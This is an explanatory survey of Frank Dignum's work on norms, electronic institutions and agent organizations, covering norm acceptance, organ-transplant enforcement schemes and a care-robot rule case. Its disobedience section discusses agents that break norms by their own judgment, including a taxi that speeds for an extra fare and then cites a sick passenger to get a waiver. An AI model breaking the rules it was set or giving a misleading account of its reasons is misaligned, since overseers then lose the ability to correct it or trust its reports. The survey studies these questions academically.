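# Frank Dignum's research on norms, institutions and organizations for autonomous agents

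## Agents that decide whether to obey a norm, 1996–2002

Frank Dignum is a computer scientist who studies how rules can govern programs that make their own decisions. According to his Umeå University staff page, he received his doctorate from the VU in Amsterdam in 1989 and worked in Swaziland, Portugal and the Netherlands before becoming Wallenberg chair in socially aware AI at Umeå, in Sweden, in 2019. His group builds computational models of norms, values and social practices.

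An agent is a program that acts on its own decisions in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, often built by different parties, acting in a shared environment, such as bidding programs in an online auction or robots in a warehouse. Since no single party controls all the agents, they need some common rules. A norm is a rule about what agents ought to do, which they can break. Researchers write norms in deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It distinguishes what ought to be so from what is so, which lets a system represent a broken rule without contradicting itself. Dignum came to the subject partly through deontic logic. In the mid-1990s, he and his colleagues worked on logics for situations in which someone has already broken a rule.

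Most of the agents Dignum designed are BDI agents, whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, perhaps wrongly. Desires are the situations it prefers, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. These terms name data structures and the procedures that update them, and the work does not depend on whether a program really believes anything.

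### Laws that no agent breaks

When Dignum took up the problem, the most fully developed proposal for keeping agents out of one another's way did not allow for disobedience. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, the journal version of work from 1992, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. One programmer could not plan for all the robots, and negotiating at every encounter would overwhelm them. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws as a middle course. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two will meet head-on. Such a law rules out some plans in advance, here any that use the left side, and in return each programmer may assume that everybody else's robots follow it too.

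For robots that cannot sense each other on a grid of n by n squares, Shoham and Tennenholtz give a law that sends every robot along one fixed, snaking route. They prove that the robots never collide and that each reaches any goal in a number of steps that grows at most as n². If the robots can sense their immediate neighbors, a subtler law with one-way lanes and first-come priority at junctions lets them plan nearly optimal routes. These guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law.

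Dignum wanted agents that could violate norms. In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), Dignum, Morley and colleagues give two reasons for not hard-wiring norms into agents. Circumstances change, so a norm may become obsolete, and agents also meet agents from other systems that follow different norms. Designers can issue new norms when the agents work in a warehouse, but not in an open market, where nobody knows which agents will join.

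Conflict between norms is another reason to let agents decide whether to obey them. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) points out that an agent with several roles, or with membership in several groups, falls under several sets of norms, which may clash. If every norm is an unbreakable constraint, an agent caught between two conflicting norms has no action left. A norm can also give the wrong result in a particular case. The 2000 paper mentions a norm against deleting files, which an agent might easily set aside for a file known to contain a virus.

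For the reasons Dignum gives, an agent in an open system needs some way of deciding about norms. Built-in constraints are still probably the right choice for preventing collisions between robots, and institutions too can make some acts impossible while only punishing others.

### Recognizing, accepting and complying

In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998), Dignum and two Italian cognitive scientists, Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, described how an agent decides whether to obey a norm. The paper's account of how an agent acquires a norm draws heavily on Conte and Castelfranchi's earlier work on social cognition. Its rule for how one goal gives rise to another builds on a 1997 paper by Dignum and Conte.

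An agent must first come to believe that a norm exists before the norm can influence it. It does not form this belief just because somebody makes a demand. It checks whether the demand follows from a norm it already recognizes or comes from somebody with the authority to issue it, and whether it applies to agents of its own kind. Even then, the agent can believe that the norm exists without being moved to follow it.

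To be moved, it must accept the norm, and here the authors' notion of autonomy does its work. An autonomous agent takes on a new goal only if the new goal serves one that it already has, and norms get no exemption. Leaving out the marks for who issues a norm and whom it binds, the rule is:

BELₓ(INSTR(O(q), p)) ∧ GOALₓ(p | r) → GOALₓ(O(q) | GOALₓ(p | r) ∧ r)

Here O(q) is the obligation to bring about q, INSTR(a, b) means that a is instrumental to b, and the upright bar means "given that". If agent x has the goal p whenever r holds, and believes that taking on the obligation to bring about q would help it reach p, then x adopts the obligation as a goal for as long as it still has the goal p and r still holds. The converse is also intended to hold, so x does not accept the obligation if there is no such p.

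For example, a marketplace may have a norm of shipping within two days. A selling agent there has the goal of attracting buyers (p) as long as it has stock (r), and it accepts the norm because it believes that buyers favor sellers who are bound by it. When the stock runs out, the agent no longer has this reason to accept the norm, so its acceptance lapses.

An agent that has accepted a norm may still break it, because the goal it has acquired competes with its other goals. It may have a more urgent goal, be subject to another norm that demands the opposite, or be unable to perform the required act. The expected punishment may also be too mild or too unlikely to make it obey. The 2000 paper has a similar list and adds two reasons: the norm may conflict with something the agent already intends to do, and the agent may work out that obeying in this particular case would defeat the norm's purpose.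 Dignum and colleagues mention this last reason but do not pursue it, although it is the most interesting, since it is the only one on the list for which breaking the norm serves the norm's own aim.

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, a 2022 survey, still describes norm-aware agents by nearly the same sequence: they must recognize norms, decide whether to follow them, and adapt their behavior if they decide to.

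### Norms and obligations in the decision loop

In *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999), Dignum divided norms into three levels. Conventions hold across a society, contracts hold between particular agents, and private norms belong to the individual agent. Dignum modelled these norms in deontic logic and used speech act theory to explain where some of them come from. Speech acts are utterances that perform an action, such as promising or ordering, and a promise creates a duty. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) treats the three levels as a way to grade how autonomous an agent remains within a system of norms.

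Dignum and Australian colleagues used a similar division in the two BDI designs they published in 2000 and 2002. In these designs, norms belong to a society or organization, while an obligation is a duty owed to a particular party, with a penalty for breaking it. The 2000 paper uses the example of office hours to explain the difference.

Suppose everybody in an organization starts work at nine. If they do so only because they take their children to school first, this is just a fact. It becomes a norm once people regard nine o'clock as the standard. They then come in at nine during the school holidays too, and colleagues can plan meetings around that time. Nobody punishes a person who arrives at ten, but someone who always arrives that late gradually becomes an outsider. Starting at nine becomes an obligation if the organization makes it a rule of conduct with a stated penalty, such as losing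 an hour's pay for being late more than three times without good reason.

Obligations and plain norms therefore influence an agent differently. A purely self-interested agent will meet an obligation when the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would lose by complying. Dignum and colleagues argue that there is usually another reason to comply, because a decent society also has a norm that one should meet one's obligations. An agent that rejects this norm may still comply for fear of the penalty. A plain norm has no such penalty behind it, so whether an agent follows it depends entirely on the benefits the agent sees in adopting it.

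Formally, both rest on rankings of possible worlds, that is, of the ways things might turn out. Norms rank worlds by their benefit to society, and obligations rank them by the penalty the agent would incur. The logic itself is the work of Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan; Dignum and his co-authors added labels for the society and the parties. Society x has the norm that p should hold when q does, written Nₓ(p | q), if two things are true:

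1. No world with q but without p ranks above a world with both.
2. In the best worlds where q holds, p holds as well.

In an office, for example, q could be "it is a working day" and p "the staff are in at nine". Obligations have the same definition, with penalties in place of social benefit. Because each source has its own ranking, an agent can have an obligation to Bill and the opposite obligation to Chris without making the logic inconsistent, but it can't have two contradictory obligations to Bill.

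The rankings affect an agent's behavior only once they are built into its program. A BDI agent runs in a loop: it picks an event from a queue, lists the plans that could respond to it, chooses one, adds that plan to its intentions, acts, and looks for new events. In the 2000 design, when the condition of a norm or obligation becomes true, a "deontic event" is added to this queue, where it competes with other events for selection. The plan the agent chooses in response need not be a plan to comply. The example given is an unscrupulous agent that might respond to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country.

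Some norms concern the agent's own intentions, and these required a further change to the decision loop. For example, Al, an information-gathering agent, has promised work to its boss Bob and its co-worker Chris but cannot do both jobs. There is also a norm that an agent should warn anyone whose job it does not intend to do. If Al considered this norm only after dropping a job, it might find that it had no way to send the warning, and that staying silent would do it more harm than the job was worth. So before the agent chooses, the modified loop adds the duties that each option would trigger. For Al, this yields eight combinations of working and warning. A socially responsible agent does Bob's job and warns Chris.

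If Chris is under severe stress and the organization has a norm against burdening people in that state, the shared rankings no longer determine which job Al should do. Al may do either, depending on its own subjective ordering of these duties. Agents can differ in "personality": a legalistic agent puts obligations above norms, a social conformist puts norms above obligations, and a selfish agent puts its own goals above both.

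### Three books and fifty dollars

The 2002 paper fully incorporates the agent's desires into the design. Its agents are called B-DOING agents, for beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals. Desires, obligations and norms are three separate sources of motivation, and they may contradict each other. The agent weighs them to form its goals, which must be consistent. The paper's running example shows how hard this weighing is.

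A man asks his software agent to buy a certain book cheaply. The agent finds it at Amazon for $40, bids $35 for a copy on eBay, and commits itself to buying through a broker called El Cheapo if the broker can get a price under $30. Then the man says he needs the book by Monday, so the agent orders from Amazon. Just then, the eBay bid wins. Before the agent can withdraw its request to El Cheapo, the broker reports a copy for $28. The agent now owes $103 for three copies, but the man needs only one and the agent may spend only $50. The two cheapest copies together cost $63, so it can pay only one seller. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10.

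| Seller paid | Cash cost | Other consequences | Favored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Public loss of reputation at eBay, some trouble with El Cheapo | Obligations |
| eBay | $35 + $10 = $45 | Some trouble with El Cheapo | Norms |
| El Cheapo | $28 + $10 = $38 | Public loss of reputation at eBay | Desires |

The agent's desires, obligations and norms each favor a different seller. Its desire to spend as little as possible favors El Cheapo, which is cheapest by two dollars. Its obligations are ranked by penalty, which favors paying Amazon, the only seller that charges for a default. This ranking assumes that a fee is worse than a bad reputation, which not every trader would accept. Under the norms, an agent should keep its commitments where it can and put public ones first where it can't, because losing its public reputation does the most social harm. This favors eBay, where a winning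 bid is public.

Dignum and colleagues point out that no general method for merging the three rankings into one has all the properties one would want. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining several rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single ranking always decides the result. Later work extended this from voters to the preferences inside one agent. A designer can give up that condition and let one ranking always decide. An agent that puts obligations first is "dutiful", one that puts norms first is "social", and one that puts desires first is "hedonistic". The designer can instead score everything on one scale, but then the weights stay fixed when they ought to vary. For example, a gain of ten dollars matters less to somebody whose income has risen.

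The paper offers two rules of thumb instead. By Rule 1, the agent follows its desires if no norm or obligation applies, or if those that apply agree with the desires. By Rule 2, it picks an option that at least two of the three sources prefer. Neither rule decides the case of the three books, where each source stands alone, and the authors say so. (Elsewhere they remark that one argument for Rule 2 would lead the agent to pay eBay. That argument needs the desires to side with the norms, and at $45 eBay is the dearest choice.)

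That leaves a fixed order, obligations before norms before desires, under which the agent would send the money to Amazon whatever the circumstances. The authors note that such an agent does not distinguish between the consequences of different situations. They sketch a better approach, in which the agent works out the state that each choice leads to and compares the "scores" of these states, but they do not say where the scores come from.

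In the end, the agent persuades Amazon to waive the fee and offers to pay eBay, but the eBay seller turns out to have misdescribed the goods, so the bid can be cancelled. The agent then buys from El Cheapo and satisfies every norm, obligation and desire, without any rule having resolved the conflict. The paper presents its contribution as conceptual analysis, which seems right, since it reports no running system or experiment.

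### When is disobedience justified?

A more serious objection than the missing scores is that an agent accepting norms only for its own ends will accept only those that suit it. Under the 1998 rule, a trading agent with no use for its competitors' goodwill has no reason to accept a norm against deceiving them, even though that is exactly the norm they care about.

The papers offer material for two replies. First, the rule does not restrict p, the goal that acceptance serves, so p could be profit, avoiding punishment or being a decent member of the group. But this leaves open who gives the agent the wish to be decent. Second, penalties can give the agent a reason to obey. The 2000 paper describes them as a counterweight to an agent's personal desires, and the 2002 paper argues that an agent which defies both norms and obligations will incur sanctions from others and so damage its own future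 plans. This argument does not hold for an agent that can reach its goals without the others' help. If an agent is that strong, or is about to leave the system for good, the designs of 1998 to 2002 can only rely on its designer having put duty first.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, approach the matter from the institution's side. Van der Torre, whose logic Dignum had used, is among the authors. They agree that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey, and they ask what the institution should do when one does. They distinguish four kinds of intentional violation:

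- **Direct disobedience.** A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. The institution punishes it, and checks whether its monitoring is good enough.
- **Justified exception.** The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, or a robot guide dog refuses the command to go forward because a car is running the red light. The institution records the breach and waives the penalty.
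- **Civil disobedience.** Activists openly post breast self-examination images on a platform that bans nudity, and accept the ban that follows. The institution punishes them but logs the protest as a reason to review the norm. (Dignum himself argued in 2025 that violations reveal values.)
- **Trolling.** A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines mean nothing to him. The institution punishes this and keeps it out of any discussion of reform.

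The 2000 paper had left this exception aside, but there is now a procedure for it. The system first establishes that a breach occurred, then checks the agent's argument against the evidence, and then decides on a response. It keeps the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them, so a waived breach stays on record and the norm still applies. By default, the system treats a breach as direct disobedience, and an agent whose justification fails the check gets no waiver. This partly answers the objection, because the agent's own goals no longer determine whether its disobedience was acceptable.

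The paper also has a method for the agent's side of the decision, which improves on a single score. For each pair of options, the agent calculates two weights, the strength of its reasons for one option and the strength of its reasons against the other. An option is acceptable if the support for it is at least as great as the weight against it, and decisive if the weight against its rival exceeds the rival's support. For the activists, open protest beats obedience because its support of 8 exceeds the 3 against it, and the weight of 5 against obeying exceeds obedience's support of 4. Open protest also beats posting in secret, by 6 to 4 on the first test and 4 to 3 on the second. The numbers were chosen by hand to illustrate the method, and both decisive results hold by a single point, so a slightly greater fear of being banned would undo them. Where the scores should come from is still an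 open question after twenty-four years.

Slavkovik and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat one set of norms at a time, assume that the institution makes no mistakes, leave out whistleblowing, and have built no system. They assume, too, that agents can give reasons for what they did. A justification passes if it is relevant, fits the agent's account of events, and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. These conditions don't establish that the agent acted on the reason it gave. For example, a taxi that speeds to fit in another fare would still get a waiver if it happened to have a sick passenger on board.

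## Turning written regulations into working electronic institutions, 2001–2010

From about 2001, Dignum and his colleagues studied how an electronic institution can enforce written law on agents built by others. The institution can observe only what these agents do and cannot inspect their goals.

This work built on the electronic institution, a software environment, such as an online auction, that regulates how agents interact. In *Norms and Electronic Institutions* (2006), Dignum remarked that researchers used the term freely, although he could find no definition of it. He borrowed the economist Douglass North's idea of an institution as a set of norms that govern a group's interactions.

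Dignum and his colleagues started from ISLANDER, a language for specifying electronic institutions, and AMELI, a platform for running them. Both treat everything an agent does as a message. Messages belong to scenes, such as a round of bidding, and each scene has a protocol that lists what an agent in a given role may send at each point. Agents from outside never address one another directly. Each sends its messages to a "governor", a program that forwards only those the protocol allows. Developers had used ISLANDER to build an electronic auction house called the Fishmarket.

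Hospitals and police forces have to follow the law, whereas an auction house can write its own rules. *From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2007) addresses two difficulties this creates. Legislators deliberately write in abstract terms so that a law covers many cases and lasts for years, but a program needs exact terms. The law also describes what should happen without saying how to bring it about or how to check it. Programmers usually read the law and wrote code that complied with it, so when the law changed, they had to go back over every design decision. Dignum's group wanted to represent the norms explicitly in the system, where people could find and change them.

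### An action the software does not have

Organ transplantation is one of the group's standard examples. In Vázquez-Salceda's *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour* (2005), a regulation forbids discriminating between potential organ recipients by age. This is easy to write in deontic logic as F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where F means "it is forbidden that". But the allocation software contains no action called "discriminate". It retrieves records, ranks candidates and assigns organs, so a monitor that watched for "discriminate" would never detect a violation.

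A counts-as rule links a concrete fact or act to its institutional meaning. It has the form "X counts as Y in context C", which comes from the philosopher John Searle. For example, signing form 32 counts as consenting to organ donation in the context of the Spanish transplant regulation.

Grossi and Dignum, in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, gave such rules a logical form in 2004:

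□ᵢA ⇝ □ⱼB, where i < j

□ᵢA means that A holds at level i, and i < j means that level i is less abstract than level j. The arrow marks a default, so if A holds at the concrete level, one may conclude that B holds at the abstract level unless that would contradict something already established there. This allows for exceptions. For example, signing form 32 under threat does not count as consent, and where two rules conflict, the more specific one can take precedence.

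Grossi and Dignum do not write out a rule for discrimination, but a transplant service could adopt this one:

□ᵢ rank-by-birth-date(x, y) ⇝ □ⱼ discriminate(x, y, age)

If the log records that the software used dates of birth to put one patient ahead of another, this counts as discrimination, and the law's abstract prohibition applies.

The levels also serve as contexts, because the same term can cover different things in different settings. Dutch law lets the police include "personal data" in a register of serious crime, and a model regulation lists what the term covers in that register, such as financial data and nationality. The list may differ for another kind of police register.

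In *Abstract and Concrete Norms in Institutions*, Grossi and Dignum (2004) give several reasons to keep an abstract norm after making it concrete, even though dropping it would be simpler. Abstract norms change less often, so they provide a stable core for the design. They also show what different institutions have in common. For example, two hospitals may obey the same national transplant law but obtain a donor's consent in different ways.

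### Down through the levels

HARMONIA is a framework for translating abstract norms into concrete norms, then rules, and finally procedures. Vázquez-Salceda presented it in *The Role of Norms and Electronic Institutions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004) to connect formal theories of norms with practical agent platforms, which had developed separately. It later became part of OMNI, a framework for whole organizations. His worked example is the Spanish transplant organization's duty to distribute organs "appropriately". The age norm can be translated in the same way.

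| Level | Vázquez-Salceda's example | The age norm, treated the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract norm | The organization must distribute organs appropriately | Nobody may discriminate between recipients by age |
| Concrete norm | It must check an organ's quality and its compatibility with the recipient before assigning it | It must rank candidates without their dates of birth before assigning an organ |
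| Rule | Every assignment follows both checks | Every assignment follows such a ranking |
| Procedure | Check quality, check compatibility, assign | Hide dates of birth, rank, assign |

Translating concrete norms into rules means moving from deontic logic to dynamic logic, which describes what is true after an action. The rule [assign(o, r)] done(ensure-quality(o)) means that after any assignment of organ o to recipient r, the quality check on o has taken place, a requirement that a programmer can build into a procedure.

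A rule can also leave agents able to break it. For example, a buyer ought to pay before leaving an auction. In the dynamic logic version of this rule, a buyer who has not paid can still leave, but leaving is a violation that carries a fine.

Finally, since ISLANDER handles only messages, the designer has to restate each rule as a condition on messages. For example, there is a violation if the software has sent a message assigning an organ but has not sent one confirming the organ's quality.

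### What enforcement requires

A violation condition alone does not enforce anything. In 2004, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, proposed attaching four further items to each norm. They filled in their scheme for a norm against assigning an organ without ensuring compatibility. With a check on the ranking in its place, the age norm looks like this:

- **Norm condition.** The allocator may not assign an organ unless it has ranked the candidates without their dates of birth.
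- **Violation condition.** The allocator assigns an organ and no such ranking exists.
- **Detection mechanism.** An alarm goes off when an assignment starts, and an enforcing agent looks for the ranking.
- **Sanction.** The enforcing agent reports the breach to the board.
- **Repairs.** The enforcing agent stops the assignment, logs the incident, waits for a proper ranking and lets the assignment resume.

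Enforcing agents cannot inspect every action in a busy system, so the platform keeps a list of actions to watch and alerts an enforcer only when one of them occurs. Some norms have deadlines, such as the rule that a heart must go to a recipient within six hours of extraction. Checking every deadline second by second would take a lot of computation, so a clock in the platform sends a signal when a deadline passes. Obligations without a stated deadline need an allowed reaction time, because no agent can comply the instant an obligation arises.

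How well this works depends on what the institution can observe. Some checks take little enough computation to run every time, or would if the platform kept the right records. Others take too much to run constantly, so Dignum and his co-authors suggest running them at night, once a week or at random, like security checks at an airport. Some checks need a person, because software cannot tell whether the data in a register are correct without another source of information. Events the institution cannot observe, such as an agent's reasoning, are the hardest to check, and for these they advise looking for some outward sign.

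The age norm can fall at either end of this scale. If a program ranks the patients, the institution can check the log to see whether the program read their dates of birth. If a surgeon chooses from records that include ages, the institution would have to infer discrimination from other evidence, perhaps a pattern in many past choices.

### Preventing violations or responding to them

An institution can make a forbidden action impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or it can leave the action possible and respond when it detects it, which they call enforcement. A governor that drops every message outside the protocol regiments its agent. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2007), Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues criticized existing electronic institutions for relying mostly on regimentation, "thereby severely limiting the autonomy of the agents". Their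 co-authors included Pablo Noriega, Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and Carles Sierra, who had helped develop electronic institutions, so this was partly self-criticism.

They proposed two additions to AMELI. The first, an integrity constraint, describes a combination of messages and circumstances that should not occur. If that combination occurs, the platform records a violation but does not block the messages. The second, a dialogical constraint, then obliges an enforcing agent to respond. In their example, an agent smokes during a scene where smoking is illegal, and an enforcer takes 50 credits from it. If the enforcer does nothing, another integrity constraint can record that failure as a violation too. This chain of enforcers has to end, and here it ends with internal agents that the institution's designers have built to follow the norms.

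Aldewereld argued for the same approach in a Utrecht doctoral thesis, *Autonomy vs. Conformity* (2007), which considers agents that decide whether to share sensitive police information. Restricting these agents to approved procedures would keep them within the law but leave them little to decide. The approach also suits agents built by other people, since the institution need not control or understand how they work internally.

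But punishment doesn't help if it comes too late or cannot reach the offender. Aldewereld and colleagues describe a bidder that wins an auction and disconnects without paying. They propose making every agent pay a deposit on entry, which the auction house can use to settle the debt. The deposit is again a constraint, though a milder one than dictating every message.

In the transplant example, a fine does not help a patient who has received an incompatible heart, so the 2004 scheme raises the alarm when the assignment starts rather than when it is complete. Although the scheme presents this as handling a violation, stopping the assignment is close to regimentation. It seems sensible to block violations that cause irreversible harm and use enforcement for the rest. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues come close to this view when they note that breaking some health-care norms is harmless, while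 breaking others endangers the patient. However, they choose between the two approaches according to how much control the institution has over the agents.

### Protocols that comply with the norms

Many agents cannot reason about norms, so an institution can give them a ready-made protocol that complies with the law. Aldewereld, Dignum and Meyer (2007), in *Designing protocols for agent institutions*, derive such protocols using landmarks, which are important states identified in a regulation. For a heart transplant, these could be "candidates ranked without dates of birth", "compatibility ensured" and "organ assigned". The norms determine which landmarks must occur and in what order. The designer then adds the messages that lead from one landmark to the next, and may do so in several ways as long as the order is kept. An agent that can reason about norms may treat the protocol as a default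 and depart from it in special circumstances.

A protocol complies with a norm if no run of it violates the norm. One proves this by showing that the violation condition is false in every state the protocol can reach. Aldewereld, Dignum and Meyer (2005) took up this problem in *Proving Norm Compliancy of Protocols in Electronic Institutions*, as did Aldewereld, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues (2005) in *Verifying Norm Compliancy of Protocols*. In the transplant protocol, the only step that assigns an organ comes after the ranking step, so no state contains an assignment without a ranking. Compliance with the six-hour limit is harder to prove, because the proof needs a limit on how long each step can take as well as the order of the steps.

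Such a proof covers an agent only while the agent follows the protocol. It also assumes that the counts-as rules are correct, so a protocol proven not to use dates of birth could still rank patients by the year they left school.

*Making norms concrete*, which Aldewereld, Dignum and others published in 2010, used the counts-as rules to monitor a running system. The monitor applies the rules to events as they occur, so it can detect when a concrete event breaks an abstract norm. An institution can therefore change how it interprets "discriminate" by changing a counts-as rule, without rewriting the prohibition.

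### Who decides what counts as discrimination?

In these papers, the designers decide what a regulation's terms mean, with the help of legal experts. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues argue that the task is manageable because the designers need only the interpretation that is valid in the electronic institution's own context, not every possible reading of the law. This makes programming easier. But while a court interprets "discriminate" when a case comes before it, after hearing both sides, the designers settle its meaning before the first patient arrives, without the patients' involvement.

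The logic does not prevent a bad choice either. Grossi and Dignum admitted that nothing in their formalism rules out a rule by which wearing a red hat counts as consenting to donate an organ. They hoped that formal descriptions of the concepts involved would exclude such absurdities. Those descriptions might exclude the red hat rule, but reasonable people disagree about less absurd cases, such as whether ranking patients by the years of life a transplant is likely to give them is age discrimination or good medicine. Older patients will tend to rank lower under such a rule, even if nobody has looked at their date of birth.

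The group knew about such cases from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of debatable cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers roller skates. The group's logic of contexts can represent both core and penumbra and show that a case is debatable, but someone still has to decide the case.

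Unforeseen cases weaken prohibitions more than they weaken obligations. Agents can comply with a law requiring consent if there is one recognized way of giving it, but a law forbidding discrimination has a loophole for every way of discriminating that the designers failed to list. Default rules help only after somebody has noticed the problem and written an exception. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, point to a related weakness, which is that in most such models the abstract term is just a label with no stated purpose. They want to add purposes so that agents can see how an institution serves their own goals. A stated purpose might also help a human or software judge reason about a case that no rule covers.

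Exceptions are hard to implement even when the law spells them out. One article of the Dutch rules on police registers requires the system to log certain retrievals of data, and a later paragraph exempts some of them. In 2004, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues found no efficient way to resolve such conflicts while the system was running, so they advised merging the rule and its exception beforehand. But the merged rule no longer matches any one article, which makes later changes in the law hard to trace. They were working on a way to store the articles separately, mark which one is an exception to which, and generate the merged version automatically.

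The group had a method and a set of formal tools, but no evidence of how well they performed in use. The Fishmarket was a working auction house, but it predates the abstract norms and the enforcement scheme. The transplant and police papers work through examples from real regulations, but report no trial in a hospital or police force and no count of violations caught or missed. In 2007 Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues still called most of their work ongoing. That same year, Grossi, Dignum and Meyer wrote in *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures* that the use of institutions in open systems had seldom gone beyond "a useful heuristics".

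### The same problem in 2026

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) take up the same task with newer tools in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. Their procedure is structured much like the one in the Utrecht papers, though they cite none of them. Developers list what the agent can do, write rules with the people concerned, check the rules against one another, build the agent, and verify that it complies. If any stage fails permanently, they cancel the project, which the authors consider a good outcome.

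Their example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The abstract principle is respect for the user's autonomy. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others look for a "proxy" that the robot can detect, here the user's assent, which functions as a counts-as rule. They conclude that when a person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes.

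Automated checks find two faults in this rule. First, another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, so if a fire starts just after the user has fallen and refused help, the robot is both required and forbidden to call. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict. The second fault is more serious. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for the user who needs help most. The revised rule applies the ban only to a responsive user, so the robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognize whether it gets an answer.

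The checking tool is an advance in handling cases that developers did not foresee. It takes a statement of what the robot must remain able to do and looks for rules that make it impossible. The developers need not have foreseen that the rule about assent would conflict with helping an unconscious user, as long as they have stated that the robot must be able to get help for such a person. Another tool checks a model of the robot's design. It found a version that finished fetching ingredients before dealing with a fall, and so called for help after five minutes instead of four.

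Calinescu and colleagues write for developers who control their own agent, so they train it on examples of compliance and violation and then add guardrails, checks that block forbidden actions at run time. This approach is mostly regimentation and has no sanctions. Dignum's group, by contrast, wrote for institutions that admit strangers' agents, where the institution can see only an agent's behavior and must respond after a breach.

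Both approaches still require judgment about meaning. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders may never agree on what a value requires, and they quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Their description of the finished guardrail is a small example of how meaning can change between levels. They write that the guardrail blocks the emergency call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies. Taken literally, this would again leave the unconscious user on the floor, which the revised rule was written to prevent.

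## Organizations of agents and the COIN workshops, 2002–2018

An electronic institution regulates how agents interact and requires only that they follow its rules. A fish auction can therefore run correctly even if nobody buys anything. A gas network that delivers no gas, however, has failed even if every agent followed the rules. For systems like the gas network, Frank Dignum and Virginia Dignum, then a colleague at Utrecht, worked on agent organizations, which are structures of roles and relations that serve a common objective. A role is a position in the organization, with objectives and duties that do not depend on which agent fills it.

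If a single team writes all the agents, it can simply design the roles and then write one agent to fit each. Virginia and Frank Dignum's *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) deals with open systems, where agents built by third parties come and go. If the duty to transport gas existed only in one agent's program, it would disappear when that agent left. As in an electronic institution, only the agents' behavior is observable, so the specification cannot refer to their plans or beliefs. An agent may also take a job for its own reasons, so the designer has to keep the agent's goals separate from the organization's objectives.

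### OperA and OMNI

OperA, a method for specifying organizations in this way, comes from Virginia Dignum's doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (Dignum, 2004). John-Jules Meyer was the main supervisor, and Frank Dignum and Hans Weigand were co-supervisors.

A designer using OperA first describes the organization without mentioning any particular agent. The description has four parts:

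- **Social structure.** The roles, the groups they form, and which roles depend on which others to reach their objectives.
- **Interaction structure.** The scenes in which roles meet, and the landmarks that each scene should reach.
- **Normative structure.** What the players of each role must, may and must not do.
- **Communicative structure.** The vocabulary and the kinds of message that the agents share.

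In a scientific conference, for example, the designer could define the roles of chair, reviewer and author. The chair depends on the reviewers for reviews, and the reviewing scene has a landmark at which every paper has three reviews. The designer lets each reviewer agent decide how to judge a paper.

Agents enter at the next stage, when an agent that wants a role negotiates a social contract with the organization, setting out the terms on which it will play that role. A reviewer, for example, might agree to take at most four papers. Agents that meet in a scene can then make interaction contracts with each other about how to get from one landmark to the next. The contracts give the organization commitments it can check and leave the agents some say over what they commit to.

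Virginia Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and Frank Dignum then combined OperA with HARMONIA, Vázquez-Salceda's framework for translating abstract norms into procedures, to create OMNI (Organizational Model for Normative Institutions). The designer specifies an organizational dimension, a normative dimension and an ontological dimension that defines the terms. Each dimension has an abstract, a concrete and an implementation level. Agents still take on roles by contract, but the designer can now trace a duty in the contract back to the law or statute it came from.

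### From capability to success

OperA and OMNI let designers describe an organization, and the Logic of Agent Organizations is meant to let them prove properties of it, such as whether it can reach its objectives. The paper appeared in 2018, but its most recent references are from 2010. The Dignums had already published a forerunner, the technical report *Towards formal semantics for reorganization* (Dignum and Dignum, 2006), and then two versions titled *A Logic for Agent Organizations*, a workshop paper (Dignum and Dignum, 2007) and a book chapter (Dignum and Dignum, 2009). The 2018 version adds roles.

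The logic pictures the world as a set of states with branching transitions between them. Each transition carries the names of the agents that influence it. In each state there are also some facts that a given agent controls, meaning that it can make them true or false. From these ingredients Dignum and Dignum build four notions, where φ is the situation to be achieved:

| Notion | Written | Condition |
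|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cₐφ | Agent a controls facts that suffice to make φ true, and φ is false in some other state |
| Ability | Gₐφ | Capability, and at least one transition that a influences leads to φ |
| Attempt | Hₐφ | Ability, and every transition that a influences leads to φ |
| Seeing to it | Eₐφ | Attempt, and a influences every transition out of the present state |

Suppose a gas shipper controls whether gas gets through a pipeline, and is therefore capable of transporting it. There are four possible next states, and the gas gets through in the first two. If the shipper influences the transitions to the first and third states, it is able to transport the gas but is not attempting to, because the gas does not get through in the third. If it influences only the transitions to the first two, it is attempting to transport the gas, but it may still fail because someone else could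 close a valve and bring about the third state. To see to it that the gas gets through, the shipper would have to influence all four transitions, and the gas would have to get through in all four states.

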